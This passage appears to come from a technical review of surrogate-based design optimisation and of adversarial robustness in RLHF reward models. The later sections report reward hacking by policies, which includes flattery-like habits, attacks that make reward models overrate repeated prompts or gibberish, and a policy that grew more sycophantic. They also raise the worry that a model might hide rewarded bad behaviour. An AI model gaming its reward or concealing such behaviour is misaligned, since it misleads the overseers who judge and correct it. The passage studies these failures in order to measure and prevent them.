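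RoMA's ablations, which remove one component at a time, are better controlled, but they cover only Hopper and none removes the brake on the step size. Training against altered weights gave a large improvement over noise alone, and adjusting the surrogate during the search added more. RoMA scored 2,467 on the task's original scale with the full adjustment and 2,183 with only the gradient term. With only the term that keeps the prediction constant, it scored 2,082. This last version is in effect RoMA without the adjustment, because that term alone gives the program no reason to change the weights. Each score is an average of 16 runs with a standard deviation of 330 to 415, so the gap of about 100 points between the two partial versions could easily be chance, while the gap of 385 between the full adjustment and none probably isn't. Flattening the surrogate therefore seems to help when its prediction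 stays fixed.

Results from different versions of the benchmark can't be pooled. In Yu and colleagues' table, plain ascent scored 399.9 on Ant, compared with 378.8 for COMs and 108.5 for the best design in the dataset. In the later version, which has a different Ant dataset, plain ascent scored far below both.

### Keeping the search near the data

A search can also avoid the surrogate's errors, without changing the surrogate, by staying close to its training data. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) does this with a second network, the source critic. The method trains the critic c to give high values to designs in the dataset and low values to those the search proposes, while limiting how steep c can be. The gap between the two average values then estimates the Wasserstein distance between the dataset and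 the proposals, up to a constant factor.

The search maximises the surrogate's prediction f(z) under the condition that the critic rates the design z at least as highly as the average design in the dataset. In practice, the program turns this condition into a penalty and maximises

$$f(z)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[c(x)\big]-c(z)\Big)$$

With λ = 0 this is the plain search, and with a very large λ the program ignores the prediction and looks only for typical designs. The best λ changes during the search, so the program repeatedly tries up to 200 values. For each value, it draws random designs, finds where the pulls of the surrogate and the critic most nearly cancel, and uses the result to estimate which λ best enforces the condition. In an ablation, no fixed λ was best on all eight tasks, and the adaptive version had the best average rank.

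One of the tasks is to design a hydrophobic molecule, with a penalty for rings of atoms. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset had a carbon ring, and 2.7% had two or more. The surrogate's typical error was 4.6 over the whole dataset but 25.5 for molecules with at least two rings. Without the critic, the search produced a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. When the critic was added, the search produced a long chain with no rings, which scored 22.1, almost twice the best score in the dataset.

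Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods and, unusually, also scored them when each could propose only one design. The table gives some of the average ranks, where lower is better. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which design to try next. Here it searches the surrogate, not the real objective.

| Method | One design | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
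| Bayesian optimisation with critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent with critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| COMs | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| RoMA | 9.4 | 7.8 |

With one design, the critic improved Bayesian optimisation's results on seven of the eight tasks. The evidence for gradient ascent is less consistent, since the critic improved results on four tasks and worsened them on three.

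COMs ranked second of the 16 methods when each was judged on a single design, but fell to the lower half when each was judged on its best of 128. RoMA was slightly worse than plain ascent with one design and clearly better with 128. On D'Kitty, RoMA's single design averaged 0.30, the lowest score in the comparison, while its best of 128 averaged 1.02, the highest. COMs scored 0.90 and 0.95. We might expect this if RoMA's smooth surrogate lets the search range widely and COMs' pessimistic one keeps it close to designs that already work. An engineer who can test only a few designs would be better off with COMs, and RoMA's advantage over plain ascent seems to depend on testing many.

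### Where these methods stand in 2026

Some of the newer methods give up on predicting scores accurately and train the surrogate to put designs in the right order. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* proposes a method of this kind called DAR. It draws pairs of designs, mostly one from the top 20% of the dataset and one from the rest, and penalises the surrogate unless it scores the better design higher by a margin β:

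$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-(f(x_1)-f(x_2))\big)$$

The program then rescales the surrogate's outputs and runs ordinary gradient ascent. The loss contains no smoothness or pessimism term.

On five Design-Bench tasks, DAR had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods published since 2024. RaM, an earlier ranking method, came second with 2.6. ROOT, which learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, came third with 3.0. The paper's theoretical argument for ranking compares upper bounds on the error of each approach, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

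The main comparison leaves out COMs and RoMA. If we add COMs' scores from the Design-Bench table above, it ranks 4.2 out of eight on average, behind DAR, RaM and ROOT but ahead of four newer methods. It has the highest score on TF Bind 10. This rank is a rough estimate because scores for the same method vary between papers. The three papers that tested COMs on TF Bind 8 report 0.973, 0.945 and 0.902, a wider range than the gap between the top three methods on that task. Still, five years of work has brought only small improvements over COMs on most of these tasks.

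Smoothness still matters when a surrogate ranks designs well. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* acknowledges that a surrogate with the right overall ranking can still mislead a search if its gradients are unstable. The paper's bound on ranking errors also includes a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the distance between the training data and the best designs, much like the error bound in the previous section. On a two-dimensional test function, ranking errors increased with distance from the training data for every method tested, including DAR.

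### Smoothness, pessimism or distance?

The evidence is strongest for limiting how far the search strays from the data. The source critic greatly improves Bayesian optimisation without making the surrogate any smoother. RoMA and COMs also limit the search. RoMA slows down as its predictions rise, and COMs takes no more steps than it trained for. Some of the gains credited to smoothness or pessimism may come from these limits.

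Pessimism has good support on the robot tasks and when only one design counts, but it did worse than plain ascent on superconductors. The case for smoothness depends mostly on ablations on a single task, where training against altered weights accounted for much of the gain. That training probably makes the surrogate smoother, but Yu and colleagues don't report its slope or its error under attack alongside the design scores, and the COMs comparison doesn't either. So neither set of results shows whether the more robust surrogates found better designs.

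An experiment to test this would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train the same network adversarially with several values of ε and measure how far an attack can move each surrogate's predictions around held-out designs. They would then run the same search on every surrogate, with the same starting designs and number of steps, and score both a single proposal and the best of 128. If larger values of ε gave better designs only in long searches, smoothness would mainly be keeping the search from going too far, and stopping earlier might work just as well. If they also gave better designs in short searches, the surrogate's gradients would be pointing in better directions, which can't be achieved by limiting how far the search goes.

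## Do learned rewards need to be adversarially robust?

Developers training a language model to write responses that people like face much the same problem as an engineer using a surrogate. Training generates far more responses than people could read, so the developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements and then optimise the language model to score highly on it. But unlike in an offline design search, they can collect new judgements during the optimisation. Much of the disagreement about whether learned rewards need adversarial robustness is about how much those new judgements help.

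### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting words. It learns from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

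A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most versions maximise

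$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the average, over responses from the current policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This amounts to a drift of log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000.

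### An adversary without intent

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors without aiming to. A typical update makes a response more likely if it scored above the average for its prompt, even if the reward model overrated it. Behaviour that the reward model overrates on many prompts therefore becomes more common. This doesn't require access to the reward model's gradient, which most attacks on image classifiers use.

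In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to reply to patients as a counsellor and another to write short stories. After 200 steps, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Reward scores rose throughout, while quality on separate benchmarks rose and then fell.

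Researchers call this reward hacking, and they use the term "overoptimisation" for the stage at which true quality stops rising. Baldo and colleagues note that developers now mostly use rewards that a program can check for mathematics and code. Learned rewards matter most for tasks that a program can't check, such as counselling.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold standard

To find out when true quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure it many times during training, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies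 and could compare the proxy and gold scores at every stage.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning. Here α describes the initial gain, and β is a fitted number, unrelated to the penalty above, that describes how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They say the RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

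The RL curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times d. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4, and is back to zero at a divergence of 55. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a divergence of 20. A modest reduction in β therefore allows much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

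Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and in the RL experiments α hardly changed with size. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a smooth improvement in robustness. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

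Gao and colleagues also explain why the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described can't fully account for the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than expected. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data, for which the proxy's learned rules no longer hold. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length when the answers are already too long. Adversarial training is supposed to remove these errors.

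In this experiment, a penalty on drift raised proxy scores for a given KL divergence but didn't raise gold scores, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should drift given the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any one prompt. If K is the allowed KL divergence, the average gain in true quality is at most

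$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A divergence larger than the logarithm can't raise this limit. If 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt (pM = 300), the largest useful divergence is about 6.4. With ten times as many comparisons it is 8.7, and the largest possible gain rises by only 17%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and growth with the square root of log M fitted significantly better than growth with M or the square root of M.

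The limit holds however the reward model is trained. If it also applies to real training, adversarial training on a fixed set of comparisons could keep quality from falling after the peak but could not raise the limit. But real responses aren't independent, so a reward model can learn about one response from comparisons between others. A training method that helped the reward model generalise better could therefore still raise the peak.

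### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Small edits of the kind used against image classifiers are a poor way to find a reward model's worst mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a second policy to write whole responses that the target model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. The adversarial policy writes a response. If the target reward model R₁ scores it above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the adversary's reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is another reward model and λ is usually greater than 1. Otherwise the reward is R₁ minus a large constant.
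2. The program keeps responses that R₁ scores highly and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. It pairs each one with an above-average response from the starting policy, and labels the adversarial response as the worse of the two.
4. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, retrains the reward model from scratch, and attacks the new model in the same way.

Adv-RM needs no human labels for the new pairs because it treats strong disagreement between the reward models as a sign of poor quality. In tests with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the adversarial responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. The weak correlation for ordinary responses is also a reason not to penalise disagreement throughout policy training, which some ensemble methods do. Adv-RM will miss a bad response if both reward models overrate it.

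The attacks worked on three leading public reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 13% to 20% for an attack that replaces words with synonyms. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of retraining on such responses.

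Policies trained with Adv-RM's reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's average score, with or without a penalty for disagreement. The strongest alternative was RRM, which adds comparisons with randomly chosen responses to other prompts.

Adv-RM raised the best quality reached only slightly. Bukharin and colleagues say that it mostly protects against reward hacking, which fits the idea that a robust reward model prevents quality from falling later in training without raising its peak by much. A developer who can measure true quality and stop training at the right moment would therefore gain little, but one who can't would gain more because the stopping time matters less with Adv-RM. The method takes 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary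 RLHF, and Bukharin and colleagues don't report what a stronger penalty on drift would have achieved without the extra compute.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, come closer to that comparison. Their adversarial training is more like the kind used for images. It combines small changes to the numbers that represent each word with misspellings, word swaps and inserted irrelevant sentences. They trained policies with drift penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, and had another language model compare the policies' responses.

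| Reward model | Penalty | Preferred to the starting policy | Starting policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.01 | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.02 | 55.1% | 37.1% |

Doubling the penalty made the ordinary reward model's policy less popular, while adversarial training made the policy more popular at both penalty strengths. In direct comparisons at the lower penalty, the judge preferred the policy from the robust reward model 46.5% of the time and the ordinary one 42.5% of the time. This gain is modest and doesn't rule out some untested penalty working as well. The judge may also share some of the reward models' mistakes.

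The policies trained with robust reward models also drifted less. This could mean that they found fewer errors to exploit, or that they simply learned less. The judge's preference for these policies counts against the second explanation, because learning less should not have made them more popular.

In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out preferences than the ordinary one, but still produced a better policy. So ordinary accuracy doesn't fully predict how well a reward model will withstand optimisation, as was also true of the classifier used to draw pictures. The adversarially trained reward models were still far from robust. An attack that swapped in plausible words, with up to 512 rounds of edits, made a rejected response outscore the chosen one in 97% of cases after medium-strength combined training,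 compared with 99% before. But the attack needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, and a policy that searches less thoroughly than the attack may still benefit from that difference.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" policy to find a reward model's flaws and an "Auditor" that uses the reward model's internal activity to recognise responses that exploit them. During RLHF, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. Exploits also transferred between tasks. For example, a Hacker that learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

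### Learned models of the world

A planner can exploit errors in a learned world model, which predicts what happens after each action, just as a policy can exploit errors in a reward model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, the plan that looks best may go through the wall. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) developed RAMBO to reduce this problem when the planner has only recorded data. RAMBO alternates between improving the policy inside the world model and changing the world model so that the policy does worse. The world model must still predict the recorded transitions accurately, so it can change most where there are no data.

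Rigter and colleagues report that RAMBO outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data. This is a success for adversarial training, but the adversary makes the world model pessimistic, as in Trabucco and colleagues' conservative models. It doesn't make the world model's predictions stable under small changes.

### Must a helper model withstand the system it trains?

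FAR.AI, a research non-profit, makes the broadest case for robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay treats a reward model as a helper that the main system could exploit, and rates the risk as high for RLHF because fooling the reward model directly increases the main system's reward. It also rates the risk as high for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. It rates the risk as lower for imitation learning, where the main system is rewarded only for copying demonstrations, and for tools that check a finished system but don't train it.

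The essay argues that greater ability alone won't make AI systems adversarially robust. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, lost 97% of its games to an adversary trained with less than 14% as much computing power. FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%. It was more hopeful about alignment methods that work even when the helper systems are vulnerable than about removing the vulnerabilities.

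Critics reply that ordinary RLHF already tolerates reward models that aren't adversarially robust. A reward model only has to be right about the responses the current policy is likely to write. If the policy finds an exploit, the exploit will appear in the next batch of responses that people judge, and their judgements will correct the reward model. Further optimisation may uncover another exploit, which people can correct the same way. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human labels, and larger models have so far needed fewer. The critics also argue that the failures would mostly be harmless and obvious, so companies would have commercial reasons to fix them. They accept, however, that the people judging responses must not be fooled.

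*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that fresh feedback helps, but warns that a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. Defenders of this position also question how many labels would be needed. The number could be manageable if one correction teaches the reward model to recognise a whole family of exploits. But if nearly every exploit needs its own correction, the number could grow exponentially, and the developer might as well have people reward the policy directly. They expect the problem to get worse when training must teach superhuman abilities, since this should take many more steps than bringing out an ability the model already has. They also worry that a policy once rewarded for bad behaviour might learn to hide it rather than stop.

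Both sides therefore expect a fixed reward model to fail under enough optimisation, and the experiments above support this. The critics predict that with regular feedback, quality will keep rising with a manageable number of labels. FAR.AI's argument implies that the number of labels needed will grow too fast, or that people will correct exploits too late.

Gao and colleagues' formula favours the critics. Suppose that developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score rises by

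$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 ends with no gain, while four rounds covering the same distance reach 5.1. This difference comes mostly from the assumptions, which imply that every new round brings as large a gain as the first. That can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions.

Aouad and colleagues' limit supports FAR.AI's view, at least for comparisons collected in advance. The useful divergence grows with log M, so each additional unit requires 2.7 times as many comparisons. Fresh feedback may not be subject to this limit, because people would be comparing responses from a policy that has already improved, whereas the theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the rest.

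Baldo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They took exploits from the counselling experiment, built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the response without exploits was better, and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. As FAR.AI would expect, a large set of corrections did not generalise well enough to prevent further hacking. The critics could fairly object that their argument depends on repeated corrections, whereas the new reward model also stayed fixed during training.

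Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, does supply repeated corrections, though from AI systems instead of people. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty to a list each time, and a second language model checks every response against that list. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.

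| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

This supports the critics' main claim, because the policy's quality peaked higher and then fell less even though the reward model itself never became more robust. Quality still fell, however, and the method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the responses on the counselling benchmark, but a different judge gave the same ranking.

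Some developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The problem apparently remains, since Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which quality also rose and then fell under this kind of training.

None of these experiments measures how many human labels are needed to keep a policy from gaining reward through exploits, which is what the two sides disagree about. One proposal from the debate would measure this. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, have people judge the results, correct the reward model, and then return the policy to its last approved checkpoint before trying again. They would move on only when people approved of what the policy learned from the corrected reward model. Returning to the checkpoint would remove any exploits the policy had just learned, and the number of extra labels would show how much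 more labelling is needed because the reward model isn't robust. If larger models needed fewer of these labels for the same improvement, the critics would be right that robustness mainly saves money. The test would still miss any exploit that also fools the people judging the results.
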